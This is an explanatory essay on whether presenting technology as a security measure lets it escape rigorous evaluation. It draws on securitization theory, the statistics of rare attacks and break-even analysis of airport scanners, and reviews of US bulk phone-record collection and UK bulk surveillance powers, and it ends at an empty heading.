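# Does security framing let ineffective technology escape evaluation, and what does that mean for AI?

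## What is security framing, and what counts as evaluating a technology?

In fiscal year 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, began posting officers to watch travellers for behaviour that might reveal a terrorist. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, did not finish a first study of whether the method worked until April 2011. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged that study inconclusive in *Aviation Security* (2013).

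Governments buy technology to protect people from terrorism, crime and war, including luggage scanners, databases of phone records, software that ranks travellers by risk and, more recently, artificial intelligence for armed forces and intelligence agencies. Critics suspect that officials check these purchases less carefully than they would check a new school programme or job-training scheme. Defenders reply that attacks may come before trials finish, and that much of the testing is not public. Judging between them requires clear definitions of "security framing" and "evaluation", because people use both terms loosely.

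Security framing means presenting a technology chiefly as protection against a threat, so that people judge it by how serious the threat is. A mayor who proposes a camera network to manage traffic will face questions about congestion and cost. If the mayor proposes the same cameras as a defence against bombers, the discussion moves to how bad a bombing would be, and people may not ask whether the cameras would prevent one.

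This kind of framing need not be dishonest, and it does not always deter critics. When GAO officials testified about the behaviour-detection programme in 2011, they introduced it by citing the attempted bombing of Northwest flight 253 on Christmas Day 2009. Yet the same auditors had already reported, in GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010), that the TSA deployed the programme in airports nationwide without first validating its scientific basis.

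### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Political scientists have a more developed theory of how threats gain this kind of influence. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures.

Security framing starts when an actor declares that something endangers the survival of a thing people value, such as the state, the nation or a way of life, and asks for measures outside normal political procedure. The actor may be a political leader, a bureaucracy, a lobbyist or a pressure group. Buzan and colleagues call this declaration a securitizing move. The move can fail, because an issue becomes securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", according to their book, as quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka,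 2016).

In an earlier chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver wrote that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be one. He took the idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied sentences that do something when spoken, such as "I do" at a wedding. On Wæver's account, an official who says "security" both describes a danger and claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. The 1998 book keeps that idea but adds that an audience has to grant the right, which was a change in Wæver's view, or at least in his emphasis.

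E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, uses France as an example. After the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, President François Hollande declared that France was at war, described the Islamic State group as a threat to the whole world, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. French security forces gained domestic powers that would have been controversial in ordinary times. Securitization theorists study what a government may do once enough people have agreed to treat a danger as existential. They do not deny that the attacks happened or that the group was dangerous, and they hold that a real threat can make exceptional powers acceptable as easily as an exaggerated one can.

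With technology, it is hard to tell who the audience is. Balzacq and colleagues point out that the 1998 book hardly says, and that scholars have since argued about how anyone would know that an audience had accepted a claim. They cite a study of the Iraq war in which Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public in 2003 but won the vote he needed in Parliament. Procurement is probably similar. Most voters never hear of a new screening system, and the people who have to be convinced of the threat are the minister, agency head or budget committee able to release the money.

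Exceptional measures can also look routine. Balzacq and colleagues describe a body of research, which some call the Paris School, on security as daily routine: shared databases, border procedures, and the habits of police and intelligence professionals. Basaran, one of the researchers they discuss, showed that governments used ordinary laws to set up waiting zones inside airports, even though such zones seem exceptional. This research matters here because a clause in a purchasing rule that exempts national-security systems requires no speech and no emergency, and it stays in force after the original fear has faded.

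The theory gives a reason to suspect that security purchases escape checks, since officials who win the right to set rules aside might set aside the rules about testing, but it gives no evidence that they do. Balzacq and colleagues also warn that the research has concentrated on cases where securitization succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how often a security claim suspends ordinary procedure. Finding that out requires looking at what agencies tested, and how.

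### What each kind of check can establish

The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK Government's official guidance on evaluation, defines it as a systematic assessment of the design, implementation and outcomes of a policy or programme. It distinguishes process evaluation, which covers whether staff delivered the programme as planned, from impact evaluation, which covers what changed because of it, and value-for-money evaluation. It recommends all three for a full understanding. A technology can be checked in more ways than these, and the different checks are easy to confuse.

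Engineers would normally start in a laboratory. They pass a hundred bags with explosives and a hundred without through the machine, and find, say, that it raises the alarm on 90 of the dangerous bags and 3 of the harmless ones. A device that fails this test should go no further. But the engineers chose the samples, packed the bags and worked without time pressure, so they have learned what the machine can do but very little about how well an airport could detect explosives with it.

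A pilot puts the scanner into one or two airports before the rest. The *Magenta Book* recommends pilots because they let officials try out design, delivery and outcomes on a small scale. Pilots reveal practical problems, such as longer queues or staff learning to wave through a certain kind of false alarm. They are weaker evidence about the whole system, because passengers at a pilot airport may differ from passengers elsewhere, and an attacker who knows about the scanner can fly from an airport without one.

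In an operational test, typical users run the system in realistic conditions. For weapons, the U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions", and *Title 10 US Code*, the Pentagon test office's summary of the law, specifies use by "typical military users". At an airport, the nearest equivalent is a covert test, in which testers secretly try to carry a threat item past ordinary screeners. The scanner that caught 90 bags in the laboratory might catch 60 in this test because tired screeners misread the screen. Even a good operational test can establish only how often testers get through, not how many real attackers there are or how many gave up because of the scanner.

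To find out whether the scanner changed anything, researchers need a comparison group. GAO's glossary, *Program Evaluation* (2021), defines impact evaluation as estimating what would have happened without the programme. The most reliable way to do this is to assign the programme at random, so that the places or people with it and those without it differ only by chance. Officials have to plan for this before the launch. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2025) notes that small changes in design, such as the order in which a programme is rolled out, can decide whether an evaluation is able to answer its questions. If an agency installs its scanner everywhere in the same month, it loses its comparison group, and researchers cannot fully make up for that later.

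Comparisons can also fail in less obvious ways. In the 2011 homeland security study, the behaviour-detection officers knew which passengers had been randomly selected, and GAO thought this might have biased the result. When the harm is very rare, as terrorist attacks are, even a well-designed comparison may record too few events to support a conclusion.

Economists then compare the effect with its cost. A cost-benefit analysis compares all the costs and benefits, usually in money. In a cost-effectiveness analysis, which is narrower, the analyst fixes one goal, such as a given detection rate, and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. Both rely on an estimate of the effect from elsewhere, and if that estimate is a guess, so is the final figure. In security, much of what people gain and lose, such as reassurance and privacy, has no market price. According to the Civil Service's *Major shift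 in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026), the new material on value for money in the 2026 revision of the British guidance covers social costs and benefits that analysts cannot express in money.

Auditors, by contrast, read documents, interview staff and check records to see whether an agency did what it should have done and whether its evidence supports its claims. For the 2010 report, GAO's auditors visited 15 airports and cautioned that their observations could not be generalised to all the others. Auditors can find that nobody has shown a programme to work, but they rarely run the experiment that would test whether it does. Readers of audit reports, particularly journalists, often mistake a lack of evidence that a programme works for evidence that it does not.

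Most agencies also keep continuous counts of things like bags searched, passengers referred and arrests made. GAO's glossary calls this performance measurement and distinguishes it from evaluation. Managers can use the counts to see how busy a programme is, but without a comparison they cannot determine whether the programme caused a result.

### Useful, effective, affordable, lawful

People who say that a security technology "works" may mean several things, and a programme can satisfy one meaning while it fails another.

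The weakest meaning is operational utility, meaning that users find the technology helpful in their work. An analyst who says that a database saved two days on a case is reporting utility. Effectiveness is a stronger claim, that the technology changes the outcome that matters, such as the number of attacks prevented, under real conditions. Saving two days on a case that other methods would have solved anyway is useful but doesn't change that outcome. Cost-effectiveness compares the technology with other ways to spend the money. If a scanner is effective but teams of sniffer dogs find as many bombs for half the price, the scanner is not cost-effective.

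Legality and proportionality belong to another family of questions. Legality is whether the law permits the programme. Proportionality, a test that judges in many countries apply to intrusions on rights, is whether the gain justifies the intrusion. The two are independent of effectiveness in one direction at least, since an illegal wiretap may well catch a plotter, and a perfectly lawful programme may catch nobody. Proportionality is more entangled with it. A court cannot sensibly weigh an intrusion against a benefit unless someone has a fair idea of the benefit's size, and if the benefit is nil then hardly any intrusion is proportionate. (The British guidance uses the same word for something else when it calls for "proportionate" evaluation. There it concerns how much evaluation a programme warrants.)

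The TSA's behaviour-detection programme shows how different the verdicts can be. In December 2012 the TSA completed an analysis of the return on its investment and concluded that the officers provided "an integral value" to checkpoint screening. This was the agency's judgement of its own programme's utility, whereas GAO had asked for a cost-benefit analysis comparing the officers with alternatives such as random screening. In August 2013 TSA officials said they planned one but had no work on it under way, and GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented. Three months later GAO reported that the available evidence did not support the use of behavioural indicators to identify dangerous passengers. The TSA could truthfully say it had analysed the programme and found it valuable, even though nobody had shown it to be effective.

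The word "evaluated" can mislead. In GAO's glossary, a process evaluation may examine whether a programme conforms to statutes and regulations. An agency can commission one and do well on it without learning whether the technology stops attacks.

### Four claims that can come apart

The complaint that security technology escapes evaluation can mean that it is evaluated less often than other public purchases, less rigorously, less publicly, or with less consequence when it fails. Each of these four claims could be true while the others are false.

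Michael German, a former FBI agent, makes a version of the complaint in Roll Call's *Evaluate Intelligence Programs Before Deploying Them* (2015). He writes that intelligence agencies "all too often" launch grand programmes without researching whether they will work. He adds that inspectors general, congressional auditors and outside watchdogs often fill the gap, but that even when they identify a wasteful programme, it is "all but impossible to end". On his account, evaluation often comes late, from outsiders, and leads to little change, so a simple count of evaluations could miss the problem.

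Judging the rigour of tests requires examining how they were designed, not just whether they took place. An agency may test every device it buys and still learn little if the tests take place only in the laboratory, if the manufacturer runs them, or if nobody sets up a comparison.

Publicity is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because the public can't tell a good secret test from no test. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use published detection rates to choose an airport or an explosive. GAO's 2013 report on behaviour detection was a public version of a sensitive report, with the material the TSA considered sensitive removed. But secrecy also prevents outside criticism of the methods, which is one of the usual ways bad studies are exposed. So weak publicity may lead to weak rigour, even though the two are separate failings.

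As for consequence, German's "all but impossible" is too strong as a general rule. The TSA ended its behaviour-detection programme in fiscal year 2017, four years after GAO advised limiting its funds. A fair test of the claim would compare how long security agencies and civilian departments keep paying for a programme after a bad result.

All four claims are comparative, but people who make them often leave out the civilian side. British guidance states that all policies, programmes and projects should undergo proportionate evaluation, but it gives only narrow cases where evaluation is mandatory, such as certain regulations and overseas aid. Plenty of civilian spending presumably goes unevaluated too. An untested scanner is therefore evidence about security framing only if a comparable civilian purchase would have been tested. Even where a gap exists, the framing may not have caused it. Security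 programmes also tend to involve rare events, secret methods and adversaries who adapt, any of which could prevent an honest evaluator from getting a reliable result, even one the framing did not influence.

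## Why is it hard to show that a security technology works?

Suppose that terrorists attack a country's airliners at random, once every five years on average, and that the government then buys a scanner that stops every attack. At first nobody can tell that the scanner is responsible, because years without an attack were common before it arrived. Random, independent events like these follow a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no attacks in T years is e^(-0.2T), where 0.2 is the average number of attacks a year. Even with a worthless scanner, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no attacks in five years and a 14 per cent chance of none in ten. Researchers usually want this chance to fall to 5 per cent before they rule out luck. Since e^(-0.2 × 15) is about 0.05, it would take about 15 years without an attack to show that even a perfect scanner works.

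Real scanners miss some attacks. If this one stopped half of them, an evaluator would have to distinguish a rate of one attack every ten years from one every five. She would need about a century of records, with ten expected attacks instead of twenty, to have a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that she knows the old rate exactly and that nothing else changed in the meantime.

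Other things usually change while a security measure is in use, which makes its effect hard to isolate. The Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed officers on certain flights. In 2017 GAO reported that the service's officials cited the absence of any hijacking of a US carrier since 2002 as evidence that marshals deter hijackers. The officials had no specific evidence of what the marshals contributed. Fifteen years without a hijacking would be long enough to rule out luck if hijackers had been striking once every five years. But airlines had to fit hardened cockpit doors by 2003, and passengers have been far readier to fight back since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

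Outcome studies, which compare the number of attacks with and without a measure, work only where attacks are frequent. Hijackings were once frequent enough, with more than 800 on record before 1986, for researchers to measure how metal detectors affected them. When attacks are rare, no agency can meet critics' demands for proof from attack numbers, and an agency's clean record is little evidence that its measures work.

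### Deterrence and displacement

When a scanner deters a would-be bomber, there is no record of it. TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), the final rule on full-body scanners at airports, argued that it was reasonable to assume the machines deter attackers. It quoted Morral and Jackson's *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (RAND Corporation, 2009), which pointed out that a radiation detector at a port could be worth its cost without ever encountering weapon material, if it discouraged smugglers from trying.

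An empty log can mean that a detector is deterring smugglers, but a detector that deters nobody, at a port nobody wants to smuggle through, would have the same log. Morral and Jackson called deterrence a concept that is "not well measured or understood".

TSA officials said that air marshals, dog teams and behaviour-detection officers deter attacks, but GAO found that they had no data on deterrence for any of these measures. The marshals alone cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015. The best evidence officials could offer was a 2014 article in an al-Qaeda online magazine that advised attackers to avoid airports with a certain countermeasure. The article is some evidence of deterrence, but an attacker who followed its advice might choose another airport.

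When security makes one kind of attack harder, attackers may switch to another. Researchers call this displacement, and they have found signs of it. Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. A later review of several such studies linked tighter airport security to about 6.8 more non-hijacking events per unit of time, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that assesses research on crime programmes. Four of the five studies behind the review's analysis used data from 1968 to 1988, so the result may not hold for today's airports. Still, an evaluator who counts only attacks on the protected target will overstate the benefit if attackers have switched to other attacks. To check, she needs data on every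 kind of attack they might choose instead.

### What intelligence officials count as success

Surveillance is also hard to evaluate because a single intercepted message seldom decides a case. Intelligence officials often compare their work to a jigsaw, in which a piece that looks worthless today may complete a picture years later. In *The effectiveness of surveillance technology*, Cayford and Pieters (2018) studied how such officials talk about whether their tools work, but did not test whether the statements were true. They analysed 42 documents from 2006 to 2016, mostly by current and former heads of the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and conducted eight interviews.

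Officials rarely discussed effectiveness directly, but Cayford and Pieters drew seven measures of it from what the officials said. The public cannot check most of them, so "outsider" in the table means an independent reviewer whom the agency allows to read its files.

| Measure | What officials offered | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thwarted attacks | The NSA director's count of 54 disrupted terrorist activities | Yes, case by case |
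| Lives saved | GCHQ's detection of plots, which "leads to lives being saved" | Barely, since someone has to guess how many people each plot would have killed |
| Organisations destroyed | A former CIA director's claim that drone strikes left al-Qaeda a shell on the Afghan-Pakistani border | In part: the decline is visible, the cause less so |
| Output | A former GCHQ director's estimate that hacking devices helps with some 20 per cent of the agency's output | Yes, but it is a count of activity |
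| Context | How well a tool complements other tools | No, because officials named no yardstick |
| Support | Other British agencies' reliance on GCHQ, and their acceptance of its large budget | In part, by asking those agencies |
| Informed policy maker | Whether the minister or president feels informed | No |

Officials later disowned the measure that a reviewer could check most directly, the number of thwarted attacks. After the NSA's figure of 54 drew attention, the agency's general counsel called the number of plots a tool had stopped "the absolute wrong question". His objection is reasonable for strategic intelligence, such as information about another country's army, which produces no plots to count, but it is weaker for tools that agencies defend as a way of catching terrorists.

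Officials also preferred to judge an agency as a whole, arguing that its tools work together. Agencies don't apply that argument without limit, which would mean no tool could ever fail. One former US intelligence officer told Cayford and Pieters that agencies shut down an operation that is not leading to intelligence. The office that oversees American intelligence has also counted how many reports, and how many important ones, each source contributed to. Cayford and Pieters concluded that cost drives such formal evaluations more than any wish to know whether surveillance works. The NSA closed its Trailblazer programme, for example, because it had run far over budget.

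### Measuring something other than attacks

When evaluators can't count attacks, they can measure how often staged threats are detected. They can run covert tests, which later sections discuss, or insert test cases into real work. At American checkpoints, for example, software projects images of guns and explosives into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, and supervisors can see how often screeners call for a search. Because the testers decide how many threats appear, the rarity of real attacks doesn't limit the measurement. Poor records can still make the results unreliable, and GAO found that the TSA could not produce scores for every airport for fiscal years 2009 to 2014.

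Economists use break-even analysis to judge whether a security device is worth its price, because detection rates are not enough to judge this and the rate of attack is unknown. They calculate how often terrorists would have to attack for the device to pay for itself, and leave officials to decide whether that rate is believable.

The best-known example is *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners* (2011), by the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller. They defined net benefit as attack probability × loss × risk reduction − cost, then filled in every term except attack probability.

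1. **Cost.** The TSA had estimated that its first 1,000 scanners would cost about $650 million a year to buy, staff and maintain. For the 1,800 it planned, that comes to about $1.2 billion.
2. **Loss.** A downed airliner with 300 people aboard costs at least $2 billion, at $6.5 million per life. For the upper end they took $50 billion, based on estimates of what the September 2001 attacks did to the US economy. The midpoint is $26 billion.
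3. **Risk reduction.** They assumed that each of ten existing layers of security had a 10 per cent chance of catching a bomber before boarding, that passengers and crew had a 50 per cent chance of stopping him, that his bomb would work 75 per cent of the time, and that a working bomb would bring the aircraft down 75 per cent of the time. Multiplied together (0.9^10 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75), these give a plot a 9.8 per cent chance of success. They then assumed that scanners would halve the bomber's chances of boarding, of detonating the bomb and of carrying a big enough one, which leaves 1.2 per cent. The difference is 8.6 percentage points. To allow for error they used a range of 5 to 10, with a mean of 7.5.
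4. **Break-even.** $1.2 billion ÷ ($26 billion × 0.075) = 0.615, or 61.5 per cent a year, which is more than one attack every two years.

They then let the losses and risk reductions vary at random within their ranges, and found that officials would have to expect between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year from US airports to be 90 per cent sure the scanners were worth the money.

The TSA's own break-even analysis, in the 2016 rule, looks far more favorable to the scanners. Officials calculated that the scanners, which cost about $205 million a year, would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. That calculation counted only the direct costs of an attack.

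The two results are closer than they look. Stewart and Mueller put the loss from a successful attack at $26 billion and the cost of scanners at $1.2 billion a year, so their scanners also have to save only one airliner about every 22 years. But they then calculated how many plots there must be for scanners to make the difference that often, given that about nine in ten would fail anyway. They call these plots "otherwise successful" attacks, which confusingly suggests that only a scanner could stop them. In their model, scanners would stop seven in eight of the plots that had beaten every other obstacle, so one such plot every 19 years would be enough to justify the cost. The dispute is therefore largely about how well the other layers already work against a competent bomber, and testers can at least measure how much the checkpoint contributes.

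Stewart and Mueller called their analysis preliminary, and it is open to several objections. Multiplying the layers together assumes that they work independently, but a bomber skilled enough to get past one may well get past the next. The equation also leaves out displacement, in which attackers switch to other targets. Some risk analysts object to assigning probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents, who will look for whatever gap the defence leaves. Stewart and Mueller (2013) replied in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* that many terrorists are unskilled and slow to learn, and that their choice of target is close to random from a defender's point of view. That seems fair for most plots, though perhaps not for the few that matter most. They also assumed that governments should weigh a catastrophe by its average cost, and a government willing to pay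 extra to avoid one may reasonably reject their threshold.

Comparing two methods avoids some of these problems. In the 2013 paper, Stewart and Mueller found that air marshals, who cost $1.2 billion a year, would break even only if more than two attacks a year would otherwise succeed. A light barrier that crew pull across the aisle whenever the cockpit door opens would cost $13.5 million a year for the whole US fleet and break even with one such attack every 200 years. Both measures address the same kind of hijacking, so the unknown attack rate and the disputed loss don't affect which ranks higher. The guesses about risk reduction would have to be wrong by a combined factor of about 400 to reverse the ranking.

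### How far the difficulty is an excuse

Secrecy may justify withholding detection rates, but it is a weaker reason to withhold an economic analysis. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, comments filed with the TSA for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) argued that an agency can publish a cost-benefit analysis without revealing technical details or threat information. They were hardly neutral, but the TSA's later actions supported their argument. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, had complained that the proposed scanner rule lacked even a break-even analysis and relied on broad references to classified reports. After the public comments, the TSA added a break-even analysis and published it, eight years after it began installing the machines.

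Deterrence also proved easier to study than officials had suggested. GAO listed ways to do it, such as letting covert testers choose their own method of attack and seeing which defences they avoid. In 2017 a TSA request for money to research deterrence was on hold for lack of funds, although the agency had roughly $7 billion a year for aviation security. After GAO urged TSA to study deterrence, officials examined from 2018 to 2021 how changes in the visibility or predictability of a defence lead attackers to shift their plans, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. The studies informed decisions about new measures, but GAO's account gives no estimate of how many attacks any measure had deterred.

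These difficulties excuse an agency that can't show that attacks fell, but not one that has never measured how often its device catches a planted threat or worked out what a cheaper method would achieve. Neither task depends on how often terrorists strike. The excuse is strongest for strategic intelligence, where there may be no threat to plant and no plots to count. Even there, a reviewer with access to the files can sample cases in which the agency used a tool and judge whether analysts would have reached the same result without it.

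## What did reviews of phone-record collection and bulk interception find?

Reviewers with security clearance have done this kind of case-by-case check in both the United States and Britain. The American reviewers concluded in 2014 that a database of the nation's phone calls had made almost no difference to counterterrorism. In 2016, a British reviewer found a proven case for three powers to collect data in bulk, meaning from large numbers of people, most of whom are not suspects.

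### Twelve success stories

The NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in late 2001, on the president's authority alone. From May 2006 it did so under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. The orders relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Every day, phone companies handed over the date, length and phone numbers of nearly every call, but not what callers said, and the NSA kept the records for five years.

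An analyst could search the database only with a number that a designated official had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The search returned every number that had been in contact with that one, then their contacts, then the contacts of those contacts. The NSA called each step a hop. If each number had 100 contacts, three hops would take in about a million numbers.

After the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme in June 2013, officials defended it by saying that 54 plots had been disrupted. But the list behind that figure was only of events in which either of two surveillance programmes had "contributed to a success story". Phone records featured in 12 of them. The other 42 relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the NSA collects the emails and calls of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies.

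The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency whose five members could read classified files, examined each of the 12 cases. It asked what the phone records had contributed and whether the FBI could have got the same information with a narrower request, such as a subpoena or a national security letter, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The Board also listed seven ways such a programme might help and counted how often it had helped in each way. Some cases count in more than one row.

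| How the records might have helped | Cases, out of 12 | The Board's view |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 | Helped agencies direct their effort, but involved no threat to the United States |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 | In nearly every case, the FBI got the same information independently |
| Sorting urgent leads quickly | 4 | Disrupted no attack |
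| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 | He had sent money abroad, and the FBI might have found him anyway |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 | |
| Discovering a plot | 0 | |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | |

The most discussed case was Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States emailed him for urgent advice on mixing explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the writer as Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he abandoned the plan after he was tipped off. The phone database's one concrete result was a previously unknown number for his accomplice Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI already knew about. Agents did not arrest Medunjanin until January 2010, so the Board doubted that the database's speed had made any difference.

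The NSA also passed on phone numbers in the investigations of a plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange and of David Headley, who helped organise the 2008 attack in Mumbai. In both cases, the numbers matched what the FBI had found by other means.

Only the case of Basaaly Moalin came close to a success. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between a San Diego phone number and a Somali number it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin, whom it had stopped investigating some years earlier for lack of information. In 2013 he and three others were convicted of sending money to al-Shabaab. The Oversight Board thought the FBI might well have noticed the San Diego number without the NSA's help, because the number had already come up in other open investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court that had read the classified record upheld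 the convictions but ruled that the collection was illegal. The judges added that the record did not support any impression officials may have given the public that the phone records were important to the case.

The result is more damaging because the agencies chose these twelve cases themselves. They had good reason to offer their best examples, so any they left out were probably weaker.

Officials also argued that the database would have helped before September 2001. Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA was listening to the safe house but did not know where the caller was. The Board replied that the NSA knew the Yemeni number, so the government could have asked American phone companies for any calls to it. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa and did not tell the FBI.

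Some officials defended the programme by comparing it to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. The Board answered that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempted airliner bombing at Christmas 2009 or the car bomb in Times Square. Three misses are not much evidence, and the Mihdhar case seems a better reply. It suggests that a bulk store is worth having only where a narrow request would come too late or would find the old records gone.

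Two of the Board's five members dissented. One of them argued that the records revealed little, that the safeguards kept the intrusion small and that the possible benefit was still significant.

### What replaced the database

*Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence*, a 2015 report by a committee of the US National Academies, examined whether software could make bulk collection unnecessary and concluded that no technique could fully replace it. When someone first comes under suspicion today, an analyst who wants to know whom he called last year needs records collected before he was a suspect. The committee saw records held by private companies as a possible substitute. The report examined what is technically possible, not how often old records have decided a case.

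Congress chose the substitute in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for each target to get the target's contacts and those people's contacts. The companies had to keep call records for only 18 months, so analysts could no longer count on five years of history.

The new programme did little better. The Board reported in February 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and led to 15 intelligence reports. The FBI already had the information in 13 of them, or got it some other way. The other two gave it new information, at a cost of about $50 million each. One led the FBI to check a person and take no further action, and the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

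By then the NSA had already stopped collecting phone records, in early 2019, after weighing the programme's intelligence value against its cost and the difficulty of keeping it lawful. In 2018 it had found that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and it had deleted everything collected under the programme. Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020. The agency did close a surveillance programme that had produced little, but this took more than 17 years from the start of bulk collection, as well as a leak and a change in the law.

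### The British review

Snowden's documents also described British surveillance, and lawsuits followed. In 2016 the government introduced the Investigatory Powers Bill, partly to set out the agencies' existing powers more clearly in law. The opposition Labour Party and civil liberties groups pressed for an independent review of the most contentious parts. The government appointed David Anderson, a barrister and the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, to carry it out.

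He examined four powers, which only MI5, MI6 and GCHQ may use:

- **Bulk interception** captures communications in transit, for instance from internet cables.
- **Bulk acquisition** obtains records of calls and messages, but not their content, from telecommunications companies.
- **Bulk equipment interference** is hacking on a large scale.
- **Bulk personal datasets** are collections of records about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies.

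The inquiry behind Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) had a good deal of access. Anderson and his team of technical, investigative and legal experts studied about 60 detailed cases and the resulting intelligence reports, read internal documents in which the agencies discussed how useful the powers were, and questioned about 85 officials. According to the UK Government's *Review of bulk powers published*, Anderson chose the team himself. He published the report without redactions or a secret annex.

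Anderson's terms of reference asked him to examine the "operational case" for the powers, which could have meant only whether they were useful in operations. He read the phrase more strictly and also considered what other methods the agencies might have used and whether those would have worked as well. The American Board had asked a similar question.

He found a proven operational case for bulk interception, bulk acquisition and bulk personal datasets. Other methods could sometimes have produced the same result, but he judged they would often have been slower, riskier, costlier, more intrusive or less effective. For bulk equipment interference he found a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case. GCHQ had not yet carried out a hacking operation that needed the bulk power, so the case could hardly have been proven.

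The powers seem strongest in cases like these two, which Professional Security summarised. GCHQ used bulk interception to find malware that a foreign crime gang had planted on a nationally important British network, and the police made arrests. In 2016, analysts used intercepted data to link a destructive cyber-attack on a European media company to other attacks. Investigators in such cases often start without a suspect, so they have no phone number to ask a company about.

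Anderson's brief did not cover whether the powers were proportionate, what safeguards they needed or whether Parliament should grant them. The minister responsible had said that proportionality was for Parliament to consider.

### Objections to Anderson's review

Liberty, a civil liberties group, had cautiously welcomed the review. The government published the terms of reference on 7 June and Anderson delivered his report on 7 August (Liberty, 2016), which was a short time to cover four powers and three agencies. He had, however, spent nine months on a wider review of surveillance law the year before. Big Brother Watch, another campaign group, pointed out in *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) that safeguards lay outside his brief, and said it was "profoundly disappointed" by his support for bulk powers.

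Some of the team had worked closely with the people they were reviewing. Bob Nowill had been a senior technologist at GCHQ, and Gordon Meldrum had been director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency. It is hard to find people who understand interception and have never worked with the agencies that do it, but these reviewers' experience may have made them more willing to accept an official's account of why another method would not have worked.

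Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, gave no interviews when his *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) came out. He wrote in a statement that day that the report spoke for itself, so his answer to such objections has to come from the report. There he noted that the agencies had given examples beyond those in the government's published case for the powers, that his team had questioned officials about alternatives, and that every team member agreed with the conclusions. On proportionality, he kept to the limits of his brief.

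These points answer the suspicion that ministers had handed Anderson a few showpieces, but the agencies still supplied the 60 cases. Selection of this kind strengthened the American finding and weakens his. If a reviewer finds that other methods would have done as well even in an agency's chosen successes, that is strong evidence against the tool. If he finds that some of those successes did depend on the tool, he learns that it sometimes works, but not how often, or how much effort went into searches that led nowhere. For that he would need a random sample of searches, including failures.

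Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016 with all four powers in it, including the one whose case Anderson had called unproven.

### Why the answers differed

The programmes themselves were different. The American database held records of calls and was meant to find terrorists with American connections. The British powers include reading the content of messages, and the agencies use them against hackers, foreign spies, child abusers and organised crime as well as terrorists. The British agencies also use their powers far more often. In 2012 the NSA searched its phone records from about 300 starting numbers. In 2015 MI5 made 20,042 applications to examine phone and internet records it had acquired in bulk, about 55 a day. Starting numbers and applications are not quite the same unit, but a tool that officers use dozens of times a day has many more chances to help.

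The alternatives to bulk collection also differed. The FBI could get most of what the database held by sending a letter to an American phone company, but GCHQ may have no company that would answer when it is looking for an unknown attacker on a foreign network.

The reviewers' outlook explains less, because the American Board reached opposite conclusions about two programmes within months. Later in 2014 it called Section 702 valuable and effective, reporting that the programme had helped to identify terrorists or plots in about 30 cases and had contributed to existing investigations in about 20 others. The Zazi emails were collected under Section 702, so the Board counted that investigation as a success for Section 702 but gave the phone-records programme almost no credit for it.

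The reviewers used different standards, though. Anderson asked whether a power had made "a significant contribution" to finding, understanding or acting against a threat, and he counted it in the power's favour if the alternative was slower. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asked whether the extra speed had changed anything in the case at hand, and then whether the gain justified collecting the phone records of nearly every American. Some of the twelve American cases might have passed Anderson's test, for example those in which the records quickly ruled out an American connection. His test was reasonable for the question he was given, but readers could easily mistake his "proven operational case" and the Board's "minimal value" for judgments made by the same standard.

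### Who checks when nobody has complained

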